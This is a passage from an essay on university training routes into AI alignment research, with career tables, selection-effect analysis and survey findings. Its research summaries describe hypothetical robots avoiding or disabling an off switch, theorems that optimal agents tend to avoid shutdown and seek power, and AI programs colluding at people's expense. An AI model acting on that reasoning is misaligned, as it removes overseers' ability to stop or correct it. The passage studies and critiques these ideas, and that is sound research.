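Carey then supposed that the designers had hard-coded obedience to the switch. The person can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. The average rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if robots can avoid the place where the switch works, a faulty robot will avoid it, and the loss returns.

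Rewarding the robot for shutting down causes other problems. A large enough reward also makes the working robots shut down, so they do nothing useful. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, carefully checked part of the system, not on all of its beliefs being right. That seems correct for an emergency switch, which is meant to work after other safeguards have failed.

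Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained why a machine might have an incentive to let people stop it, and under what conditions. Because they stated their assumptions, Carey could show exactly which one a programming error would break. Their paper appeared at IJCAI, a major AI conference, in 2017, and Carey's at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2018, so both the theorem and the criticism were peer reviewed.

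The game leaves out much of the original problem. It has one robot making one decision, so the requirement about systems that build other systems doesn't arise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admitted that the person in their game is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to act.

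The problem was defined well enough for other researchers to build on. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it in the standard form game theorists use when players have different information. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) included corrigibility among 29 research directions and cited Carey's objection.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examined a robot that infers a person's goal from their actions. If one action is the best way to achieve either of two goals, the robot can't be sure from that action which goal the person has, however rational the person is.

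### Programs that read each other's code

Andrew Critch, by contrast, worked out a result about cooperation at MIRI before moving to CHAI. The result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, so two rational players normally both defect and get 1 each.

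Unlike people, computer programs can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. It is safe from exploitation but very fragile, because adding a comment to one copy, or translating it from Python into C++, makes both copies defect.

FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, although it seems that neither could cooperate first, so both would find no proof and defect. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as Critch had.

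#### Why FairBot cooperates

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. In the theorem, □p means "p is provable" in a fixed system of arithmetic. If the system can prove □p → p ("if p is provable, then p is true"), it can also prove p.

A consistent system can't prove that it never proves anything false, although one would expect a trustworthy system to be able to. If it could, it could prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 1 = 2, so it would be inconsistent.

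The proof uses a sentence, ψ, that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then p".

1. Suppose that ψ is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that ψ is provable.
2. Together, ψ and the fact that ψ is provable imply p. So p is provable.
3. By assumption, p is true if it is provable. So p is true.
4. These three steps prove "if ψ is provable, then p", which is equivalent to ψ. So ψ is provable after all, and therefore p is too.

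Let p be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". Their code shows that if p has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. That is the assumption Löb's theorem needs, so p is provable, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This argument assumes FairBot has unlimited time to search. Mihály Bárász and others at MIRI had studied such idealised agents, but no computer could run them. A real program has to stop searching at some point, say after checking every proof shorter than k characters, and then the ordinary version of Löb's theorem no longer applies.

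Critch proved a version that does. Write □ₙp for "p has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement that depends on the search limit k. Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

where the permitted length f(k) grows quickly enough with k. Then the system can also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Most of the difficulty lies in tracking the proof's length, which grows with each step of Löb's argument. Combining a proof of a characters with one of b characters, for instance, takes about a + b characters plus a fixed number more. Critch had to show that the total stays within the limit. He counted characters rather than lines because a three-line proof could still have a line too long for any computer to store.

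The theorem covers many programs besides FairBot. Given high enough search limits, any two programs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, even if their code is otherwise quite different. Such a program can also be safe from exploitation, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

#### From MIRI to a logic journal

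According to CHAI's 2020 report, people at MIRI had conjectured the result but found it difficult to state rigorously enough for peer review. Critch first formalised it at MIRI and saw it through review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. The 2016 version, which lists MIRI as Critch's only affiliation, already has the main definitions and theorems. CHAI therefore didn't train Critch to produce the result, but it gave him a university base from which to finish publishing it, and referees in logic checked the work.

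Those referees were well placed to judge the proof, but not whether the result would make AI safer. Russell and CHAI's staff argued that the result could matter if different countries and companies build powerful systems that need to cooperate. Critch compared the approach to how Thomas Schelling began studying nuclear deterrence, by analysing very simple games.

The simple game assumes that each program can read the other's entire code and prove things about what it will do. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so a guarantee that holds only for "large enough" search limits may be of little practical use. The payoffs also cover only the two players, so if the programs were AI systems, they might cooperate at people's expense.

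Löb's theorem also mattered at MIRI because it limits how far a system can trust even its own proofs, which makes it hard for an agent to trust an improved version of itself. Critch applied the theorem successfully to cooperation, but this did not solve the problem of trust. If anything, he showed that a similar limit applies to systems with bounded proofs.

### Do most goals favour gaining power?

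The third idea comes from Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "basic AI drives" and Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with different goals will pursue many of the same means. Critics replied that this attributed human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle part of the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

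Alex Turner wrote the paper during the PhD, with Logan Smith, Prasad Tadepalli, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch. CHAI supported Turner, Shah and Critch.

#### A fork in the road

Turner and colleagues studied agents in a Markov decision process, a standard model with states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal agent chooses the actions that bring the most reward over time.

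Imagine an agent at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches a single end state. If it goes right, it can choose among three. It stays forever in the end state it reaches. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way don't matter.

Suppose nobody knows the agent's goal, and the rewards of the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. If the left end state is shutdown, the agent has a reason to avoid it under three-quarters of these goals.

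The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, and E averages over possible goals. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step's reward counts compared with the step before. Subtracting R(s), the reward for the current state, leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

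If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of n independent draws averages n/(n + 1). For a very patient agent, the left-hand state therefore has power 1/2, and the state where it can choose among three has power 3/4. Going right is more likely to be optimal and also gains the agent power.

#### What "most goals" means

Real goals are not random draws, so Turner and colleagues needed a definition of "most" that did not assume independence. They considered every way of rearranging a goal's rewards among the states. If the four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements. The 4 is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18.

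The general proof uses a similar comparison. In any arrangement that favours going left, swapping the left-hand reward with that of one particular state on the right produces an arrangement that favours going right. Different arrangements that favour the left always produce different ones that favour the right, so at least as many arrangements must favour the right as the left.

The same argument works in much larger environments and when the rewards are uncertain. It requires, roughly, that one set of long-run outcomes contain a relabelled copy of the other, and that both sets be suitably separate from the remaining options. Agents that care about long-run average reward will then tend to prefer the larger set.

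In many models, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most scoring systems make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man. Under the game's usual rules, most scoring systems make it optimal to avoid being caught immediately, because a living player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes.

The result can fail when its conditions aren't met. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one path keeps three end states open and another leads more directly to two of them. The first path gives the agent more power, but it is optimal for only a third of goals because it is a detour for the rest.

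In a 2019 blog post, Turner had first claimed, without such conditions, that optimal agents tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, and Shah pointed out the mistake. Turner corrected the post and later spent several hundred hours extending the theorems and explaining what they did and didn't imply. The finished paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, so colleagues and forum readers had caught a major error well before the conference accepted it.

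#### What the theorem left out

The original worry was about machines that take power from people, but Turner and colleagues' theorem includes only an agent and its options. They acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others, and only conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also warned that their results covered optimal behaviour in finite environments that an agent can see completely, and did not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

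A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally. It covered any decision-making process that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the agent's goal. If more settings point the process to the right of the fork than to the left, most settings will lead it right, even if it often makes mistakes.

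Turner was already having doubts about the wider approach. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he said that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the properties people want from a transformative AI system, and gave the power-seeking paper as part of the reason.

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the original post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In training, a reward changes how a system behaves in future, but the system need not end up pursuing reward. A theorem about agents that maximise reward may therefore reveal little about trained systems.

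A commenter on the forum had raised a related objection years earlier, arguing that optimal behaviour in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and that studying it would mislead people. Turner disagreed at the time and later called this a serious error that had made the work much less useful. Peer review had helped establish that the theorem was correct, but people on the forum were the first to question whether it was about the right kind of agent.

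The philosopher David Thorstad has since made three further objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He first distinguishes finding power useful from seeking it even when that would be catastrophic for others. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. The theorem shows that many agents have a reason to avoid shutdown, but not that they would want to disempower humanity.

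The second objection is that the result depends on how one counts states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If nine such states replaced the one end state on the left of the fork above, the left would have nine of the twelve end states, and the same calculation would give a 3/4 chance that going left is best. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy solution, which is to add harmless states. If it is wrong because an agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, it is unclear why counting states should have predicted anything about shutdown.

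Finally, Thorstad argues that an agent follows its own goal, not rearrangements of it. An agent that values shutdown most will choose it, even if nearly every rearrangement of its rewards would make it do something else. Counting rearrangements would be informative if small changes in design or training tended to shuffle an agent's goals in this way, but the theorem gives no reason to think they do. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noted that some arrangements are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. The follow-up paper doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to say which settings are likely.

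Turner's academic work gave the debate a definition of power, conditions under which seeking it is optimal, and a counterexample to the claim that it always is. A DeepMind researcher reported often sending colleagues the NeurIPS paper to explain the worry, because they took it more seriously than Omohundro's original. Another reader thought nobody should cite the NeurIPS paper as formal proof of a core argument about alignment. Both had a point, since the paper made the worry easier to discuss but did not prove that real AI systems would take power from people.

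## How much did these routes contribute to later careers?

Many people who trained at CHAI, in FHI's Research Scholars Programme, or under Marcus Hutter and Prasad Tadepalli went on to good research jobs, some of them in alignment. It is much harder to say how much their training contributed, because CHAI and FHI mostly published people's next jobs, not their whole careers, and neither seems to have published a comparison with similar people who trained elsewhere.

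### Where people went next

In 2020, Russell and CHAI's staff named four former students they thought were likely to make substantial contributions to alignment. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists the new jobs of six people who had left between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. It counts all six as students finishing PhDs, although it also says that one of them, Karthika Mohan, had been a postdoc. Two people are on both lists, so the lists name eight people in total.

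Ten scholars left the RSP in autumn 2020. The Future of Humanity Institute announced what eight of them planned to do next, and the other two did not want to make their plans public yet.

| Person | Route | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | CHAI | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Jaime Fisac | CHAI | A year at Waymo (self-driving cars), then assistant professor, Princeton |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | CHAI | Assistant professor, MIT |
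| Rohin Shah | CHAI | Research scientist, DeepMind |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | CHAI | Postdoc, Cornell Tech |
| Vael Gates | CHAI | Postdoc, Stanford |
| Karthika Mohan | CHAI | Assistant professor, Oregon State |
| Thanard Kurutach | CHAI | Research scientist, Cruise (self-driving cars) |
| Chris van Merwijk | RSP | Researcher, FHI's AI safety team |
| Ondrej Bajgar | RSP | Offer of a machine-learning DPhil, Oxford |
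| Carina Prunkl | RSP | Postdoc in the ethics of AI, Oxford |
| Ashwin Acharya | RSP | Research analyst on emerging technology |
| Cassidy Nelson | RSP | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team, alongside a DPhil |
| Max Daniel | RSP | Project manager of the RSP |
| Ozzie Gooen | RSP | Running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute on a $200,000 grant |
| Xavier Tierney | RSP | Master's in economics, London School of Economics |

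Only three of these 16 people clearly went into jobs in alignment. Shah joined DeepMind's technical AGI safety team and van Merwijk joined FHI's. MIT hired Hadfield-Menell as a professor after a job talk on the risks of misaligned AI, and CHAI knew of nobody else a major university had hired as a professor after a talk on that subject. Bajgar might be a fourth, since he had written about alignment as a scholar.

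The count is higher if it includes research on neighbouring problems. CHAI judged that 33 of the 44 papers Sadigh had written since July 2016 were directly related to its goals, along with 12 of Fisac's 21. Many of these were about how robots can learn what people want. But one of CHAI's examples was a paper on reducing congestion on roads that human drivers share with self-driving cars. CHAI reasonably considered it an early study of interactions between many people and many AI systems, but few people would call it alignment research.

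Gates is also hard to classify. They started a neuroscience PhD at Berkeley, came to CHAI through an interest in computational models of the mind, and did one technical AI safety project that was not the focus of their thesis. At Stanford, they combined AI safety with social science and helped build the field. They told Nonlinear, an organisation that interviewed eleven people about their routes into AI safety, not to count them as an AI safety researcher.

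Hutter's best-known students had successful careers. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, where Jan Leike and Tom Everitt later worked on safety. Leike then co-led a large alignment team at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Tadepalli's student Alex Turner also went to Google DeepMind. But these are the students people in alignment remember, and Hutter also supervised others.

Some of them went on to work with newcomers. According to the Foresight Institute's profile of Adam Gleave, he spent time at DeepMind with Leike and did a PhD under Russell at CHAI. Gleave, Leike, Legg, Russell and one other researcher later published a paper on measuring the difference between two reward functions. Gleave finished too late to be on either of CHAI's lists, and went on to co-found FAR AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research. A list of first jobs after CHAI in 2020 or 2021 therefore misses some of CHAI's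 most relevant alumni, and it cannot show who later left the field.

### Would they have succeeded anyway?

A programme's entrants may do better than the applicants it rejects partly because it chose people who were already more likely to succeed. This is called a selection effect. Suppose half of a programme's entrants become alignment researchers, compared with 10% of the applicants it rejects. If 40% of the entrants would have become alignment researchers anyway, the programme added only 10 of the 40 percentage points between the two groups, and selection accounts for the other 30.

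In symbols, let Y₁ be a person's outcome with the programme and Y₀ the same person's outcome without it. The difference between entrants and everyone else is

E[Y₁ | entered] − E[Y₀ | did not enter] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | entered] + (E[Y₀ | entered] − E[Y₀ | did not enter])

The first term on the right is what the programme added for the people who entered, and the term in brackets is the selection effect. Nobody can observe E[Y₀ | entered] directly, because it depends on what the entrants would have done if they had not entered.

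Both CHAI and the RSP were very selective. CHAI also chose its four alumni in 2020 partly because they already had influential jobs, so their success is weak evidence of how its typical student fared.

CHAI doesn't deserve all the credit for Sadigh's and Hadfield-Menell's later careers. Sadigh collaborated with Anca Dragan but was in another Berkeley professor's lab, and she finished her PhD in 2017, only about a year after the centre opened. The case for crediting CHAI is stronger for Hadfield-Menell, because he developed the assistance game with three of the centre's founding professors.

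A programme can change a career by getting someone interested in the subject, teaching them to do research, or helping them get a job. CHAI introduced Gates to AI safety and seems to have got them interested in it. Fisac became interested through Russell's 2016 course. These cases are better evidence of influence than someone getting a good job after leaving Berkeley, since many computer science students there do.

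In other cases, the interest came first. Turner had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and worked through much of the mathematics in MIRI's research guide before applying for CHAI's internship. Bajgar had worked on machine learning at IBM and started to worry that the field was moving quickly without enough thought for the long term. He already knew machine learning when he joined the RSP, which gave him two years to act on that worry.

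William Saunders's career shows how hard it can be to divide credit among these routes. He learned machine learning during a master's degree and a year and a half at Google, attended MIRI's summer programme, interned at FHI, and started a PhD but left before writing a thesis. He then worked at the nonprofit Ought and later joined OpenAI's alignment team. MIRI, FHI and two universities could all reasonably count him as a success.

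Nonlinear warned that its eleven interviewees were not a random sample and did not include people who had given up. Three had left PhD programmes, and almost all the others had a PhD or were working on one. The interviews show that people could succeed without finishing a PhD, but not how often those who tried succeeded.

### What a fair comparison would need

The RSP's managers had a sensible plan for measuring its effect. In 2020 they were asking scholars how useful the programme had been and what they would probably have done without it. They were also comparing scholars with some people who had narrowly missed joining, and they expected to check on former scholars again after a few years.

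They had no plans to publish any of this, because there were so few scholars that protecting their privacy would be hard. One manager liked the idea of publishing summaries once there was more data. No summaries seem to have appeared, and FHI closed in April 2024.

People who narrowly missed a place are a good comparison group because they resemble those who got in. People who turned down an offer are an even closer match by the selection committee's judgment, but they may have declined because they had a better option. With either group, researchers would need to follow everyone, including people who left early, and decide in advance what counts as success. For instance, experts could judge each person's research five years later without knowing where that person had trained.

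The comparison would also measure the RSP against whatever the others did instead. Some would have started a PhD or joined another organisation, so finding no difference might mean that the alternatives were equally good, and would not show that the RSP had taught nothing.

The small number of participants is a bigger problem. If 50% of scholars and 30% of those who narrowly missed a place went on to do alignment research, that would be a large effect, but a study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. The RSP's first two cohorts had 19 scholars combined. With 19 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points in either direction, which is larger than the 20-point effect. Even the best possible study of the RSP would therefore have been suggestive at most.

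CHAI could have compared its PhD students with people whom Berkeley admitted but who went to another strong university. The second group would have had similar grades and references, though perhaps less interest in alignment. Those who had mentioned CHAI in their application statements would have been the best match. CHAI might have needed several years to find enough of them, since its record intake, in 2020, was six students.

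### What people said had influenced them

Surveys offer a different kind of evidence, people's own accounts of what mattered to them. Open Philanthropy ran one in autumn 2020 to learn what had helped people do valuable work on the long-term future, including work on AI risks. It invited 242 people and 217 replied. Open Philanthropy had asked advisers in several fields to recommend promising people, and acknowledged that some of these advisers worked at organisations the survey covered. Leaders of FHI and MIRI had also commented on the survey's design.

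For the main question, respondents said what had increased the good they expected to do, compared with others of similar ability and background, and then picked the four most important influences. Fewer than 16 people, or about 7% at most, picked FHI, but Open Philanthropy reported that this still placed it fifth on that measure before any respondents were given extra weight. Answers ranged from medical school to "my mom", so no single organisation could get many votes.

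In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose also lists FHI among the influences that ranked near the top on several of the survey's measures, along with Bostrom's writing, which the survey counted separately. Neither MIRI nor CHAI is in that group or the next one down. The second group does include the Center for Applied Rationality, partly because of the workshops and summer programmes it ran with MIRI, for which Open Philanthropy gave the two organisations equal credit.

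This does not mean that MIRI and CHAI had little influence. Open Philanthropy published only the top ten for each measure, because it feared people would read too much into low scores. CHAI was also much smaller than some of the organisations near the top, and the scores were not adjusted for size.

We can infer very little about the RSP from the result for FHI. Most of the influences people reported dated from 2015 to 2018, and the RSP only began in 2018. People could also have picked FHI because of a job, an internship, or a conversation there.

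The survey probably also missed ordinary academic training, because respondents were asked not to list things, such as going to university, that most of their peers had also done. Someone who learned to do research from a good PhD supervisor might have left that out and named the book that first got them interested in AI.

Rose's main warning was that the survey mostly covered success stories. Answers also depended on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy closely checked the answers of 50 respondents, and about a fifth of them had first named one organisation, piece of writing or discussion group among their four main influences, then preferred a different one after seeing a list. Respondents were not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the listed organisations and might fund the respondents too.

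*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya, reports that nine of 329 people (3%) in a similar 2023 survey named FHI among their top four influences. University groups (student clubs, not research groups) got 82 mentions, 80,000 Hours got 66, and the writing of MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky got 37. The table includes influences that only five people named, but it doesn't include MIRI or CHAI.

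By 2023, many respondents would have entered the field after FHI stopped hiring, and some were policy staff or ran training programmes. Asya works for the funder that ran the survey, now called Coefficient Giving, and wrote the post to encourage more people to do that kind of work. Even so, the low number for FHI makes sense, because clubs and books can reach thousands of people, whereas the RSP took about ten a year. A small programme can matter a great deal to its few participants and still barely show up in a survey of the whole field.

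### Does good supervision matter in other sciences?

The best evidence that teachers affect PhD students' careers comes from Nazi Germany, where the government dismissed about 18% of mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, including some of the most eminent. Some departments lost several leading mathematicians, while others lost none. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these dismissals to study how a sudden change in teacher quality affects students.

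The best students usually go to the best departments, so comparing departments mixes up the quality of the teaching with the quality of the students. The government did not dismiss professors because their students were weak, so if students in the departments that lost eminent professors then did worse relative to students elsewhere, the loss is a likely reason.

Waldinger found that a one-standard-deviation improvement in department quality raised a student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, their chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and the chance that anyone would ever cite their work by 16 points. If quality follows a bell curve, a department one standard deviation above the average is better than roughly five in six. According to Times Higher Education, the dismissals did the most harm to the careers of students whose supervisors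 had been highly cited.

This design deals with selection much better than any work on alignment does, but it doesn't show how the professors helped. They may have taught students to do research, or introduced them to editors and recommended them for jobs. Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of a department mattered a great deal to its PhD students but did not affect how productive its professors were. The professors depended more on good co-authors, who could be anywhere. Waldinger attributed the difference to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their university. Turner had to build a network from Oregon, whereas CHAI's students had one at their own university.

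Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi studied mentors who later won scientific prizes. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* summarises their 2020 work as finding that having such a mentor was associated with a two- to four-fold increase in a student's chances of winning a prize, joining the US National Academy of Sciences or becoming a scientific star. The mentors had not yet won their prizes, so students could not have chosen them for that reason. But able students may have recognised able mentors, and mentors may have picked the most promising students. Prizes are also so rare that most students will not win one even with four times the chance.

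Simply having a mentor seems to matter much less than having an outstanding one. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a review of 166 studies that found a correlation of 0.19 between having a mentor and academic success. Squaring that correlation shows that having a mentor is associated with less than 4% of the variation in success.

Many of CHAI's students had several mentors, and there is also some evidence that this helps. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, and found that PhD students benefited from having more than one supervisor. When the supervisors had very different backgrounds, students were more likely to do very well but also more likely to fail. The study measured success by how many PhD students someone later supervised, so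 Shah's move to DeepMind would count as less successful than Hadfield-Menell's move to MIT, although both kept working on alignment.

*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) covers 18,856 biomedical researchers who had done both a PhD and a postdoc. Their postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than their PhD supervisors did. This somewhat supports Owen Cotton-Barratt's idea of giving people with a PhD another two years and new mentors. However, all these researchers had stayed for a postdoc, and biomedical postdocs usually work in a specialist's lab, which the RSP did not offer.

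Waldinger's results probably apply best to Hutter's group. Like the German mathematicians, its students proved theorems that other mathematicians could check. In the less settled parts of alignment, a professor's citations are much weaker evidence of an ability to teach students to choose useful problems. If John Wentworth is right about tacit knowledge, a good mentor would matter even more there, because students have less to learn from textbooks. But good mentors would also be harder to identify, and a persuasive mentor with the wrong idea could set back a whole group of students.

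## Where did the university routes fall short?

### Places

Nobody seems to have counted how many newcomers universities could take each year, but figures from CHAI allow a rough estimate for 2020. Russell reported about 25 PhD students there that September. If each stayed five or six years, CHAI would need to admit four or five a year to stay the same size. It was still growing, and took six that autumn.

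The RSP's first two cohorts had nine and ten scholars, and it planned a third cohort of eight. Only four of the first 19 scholars had an identifiable alignment project. FHI also offered up to eight doctoral scholarships across many subjects for 2019–20.

Other PhD supervisors are the hardest to count. Gleave's guide *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, last updated in July 2020, recommended two professors at Stanford and two at Toronto, as well as the groups at Berkeley. Adding Hutter, Tadepalli, Liang, Courville, McIlraith and Osborne to those four professors makes ten. If each took a student interested in alignment every two or three years, together they would take three to five new students a year.

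| Route | New places a year | Likely to involve alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI PhDs | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| RSP | 8–10 | 1–3 |
| FHI doctoral scholarships | 0–8 | 0–2 |
| Other PhD supervisors | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Total | 15–29 | 8–16 |

The best guess is therefore about a dozen alignment places a year, but the real number could easily have been 6 or 20. The rate for other supervisors is an assumption, and the list surely leaves some people out. The table may also count someone twice, such as an Oxford student of Osborne's with an FHI scholarship. Short placements added about eight CHAI interns and three technical fellows on FHI's summer programme in 2020.

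A shortage of mentors limited how many people could enter the field this way. In *Interested in AI Alignment?*, written as CHAI was forming, Andrew Critch promised to help anyone who got into a suitable Berkeley programme find a supportive adviser. He would not help people get in, because he could mentor only so many and was relying on Berkeley's admissions process to choose them.

A dozen places a year was a sizeable intake for such a small field. One count found only 37 people working on alignment full-time in 2020, so universities were taking on about a third of that number each year. They could also add places whenever another professor became interested, without setting up a new organisation. Critch wrote that he could not have confidently made his offer two years earlier, because few tenured professors would then have accepted a student who wanted to work on alignment. Gleave thought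 most advisers would let students spend at least part of their time on alignment, especially later in the PhD, and those students are not counted in the table.

### Getting in and finishing

Applicants usually needed research experience before a good university would train them to do research. Gleave, who had been involved in Berkeley's PhD admissions, thought people without a publication were extremely unlikely to get into a top-five programme. Reviewers also had little time to spot unusual promise. One of Gleave's colleagues read 120 applications in a year and spent about eight minutes on each, although a typical application was 20 to 30 pages long.

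Gleave advised people who didn't get into a top group to consider gaining experience for one or two years before reapplying. They might then finish an American PhD six to eight years after their first degree. British PhDs could take as little as three years, but applicants had to find a supervisor and agree on a topic before applying. Some students, like Rohin Shah, came to alignment only partway through their PhDs.

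The RSP was quicker and less strict about degrees, but it took very few people. Most students and scholars also had to move to Berkeley, Oxford or another university city, and people from abroad needed an offer before a university could help them get a visa.

People who taught themselves agent foundations could start wherever they lived. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth described leaving a data-science job in late 2018 and getting a first grant about a year later, after trying several other things. Wentworth guessed that someone with a similar background who knew from the start what they wanted to do would need only a few months. Applying for a grant took about a day, and a decision usually came within about a month. Wentworth expected to earn about $90,000 that year.

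This route had its own entry requirements. Wentworth was writing mainly for people who already had the technical skills, which probably meant a graduate-level education but not necessarily a PhD. Wentworth had not attended graduate school but had taken undergraduate courses much like those of a PhD programme.

The two routes also cost people money in different ways. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Critch's *Deliberate Grad School* reported that good American programmes paid tuition and a stipend of around $25,000 a year. Living on that amount for three to twelve months without an income would take roughly $6,000 to $25,000 in savings. PhD students didn't need these savings, but they gave up several years of higher pay. People could also start while working. One commenter on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* had moved into alignment without a gap in employment,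 but warned that some jobs leave no time or energy for anything else.

The main argument for a long PhD is that the training takes years. Gleave thought that learning to choose research questions, or to do theory, generally takes a long time and involves working with experienced researchers at a university or industrial lab. He recommended that everyone also apply for the labs' residency programmes, since they could still start a PhD a year later. Students could produce useful research during a PhD, though they would probably do their best work near the end. Wentworth's few months were enough to start working independently, but they didn't include a dedicated teacher.

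### The pressure to publish

In *Deliberate Grad School*, Critch warned that the research most likely to win a good postdoc is often not the most useful. A topic may be valuable because few people work on it, but for the same reason it may be too unfashionable to impress an employer. Critch got his first choice of postdoc after a mathematics PhD, turned it down to trade stocks, and then joined MIRI. He thought he might have done more valuable work as a student if he had decided earlier not to take a typical postdoc.

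Critch still recommended a PhD to people who would use it deliberately. He advised them to choose a flexible programme, such as mathematics or theoretical computer science, because laboratory work can take a long time however clever the student is. If they couldn't write a thesis on something important, they could choose a more popular subject close to it and study what they liked in their spare time. Critch had used his own spare time to co-found the Center for Applied Rationality. He had also learned from his adviser, Bernd Sturmfels, to exchange rough drafts quickly with a co-author instead of agonising over each revision, which is the kind of working habit that apprenticeship is supposed to pass on.

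Some readers doubted that students would have so much free time. One had never seen a student in a rigorous programme who had plenty of free time and could pass the qualifying exams without studying hard. Another thought that finding a powerful and wise mentor was the whole point of graduate school. If so, a student who writes a thesis on another subject and studies alignment alone in the evenings misses the best part of the training.

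Gleave's advice shows that the pressure to publish could begin before a PhD. He thought safety topics could be harder to publish on, and that mentoring was often more limited in such a new field. An internship at CHAI or FHI would teach someone more about alignment, but might help a PhD application less than an ordinary machine-learning internship. He also told applicants to put the quality of a programme ahead of the chance to work on topics they thought important, because students often change subject and learn a great deal from others in their programme. This is sensible career advice, but it means putting off some alignment research, and a student who succeeds in another subject may never come back to it.

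The value of a PhD also depended on the job someone wanted. In *FAQ*, Shah (2021) distinguished between people who lead alignment research, who usually had PhDs, and people who help carry it out. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave later adopted Shah's term "research lead" for someone who comes up with ideas, chooses among them and decides how to respond to the results. He considered people who could develop a convincing new research agenda to be rare and especially valuable. In *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had quit a PhD described often dropping ideas for experiments because there didn't seem to be enough computing power to run them.

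CHAI had a good reason to accept the pressure of publishing at mainstream AI conferences. Russell and CHAI's staff wrote that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". They believed their conference papers had helped make AI safety respectable, which would make it easier for others to publish. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety had any real science in it.

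It's difficult to tell how far students would have moved to harder problems without the pressure to publish. CHAI's 2020 report listed a theory of embedded agency, a subject at the centre of MIRI's work, among its plans. Its students had mostly worked on problems that led to a theorem or an experiment, as conference referees would expect. But Turner blamed a similar preference partly on the pleasure of proving theorems, so it might have persisted without referees. MIRI's researchers were largely free of referees and still made less progress than they had predicted. The need to publish probably steered students towards questions they could finish in a few months, which is a drawback for the field but can be good for a beginner.

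### The freeze at Oxford

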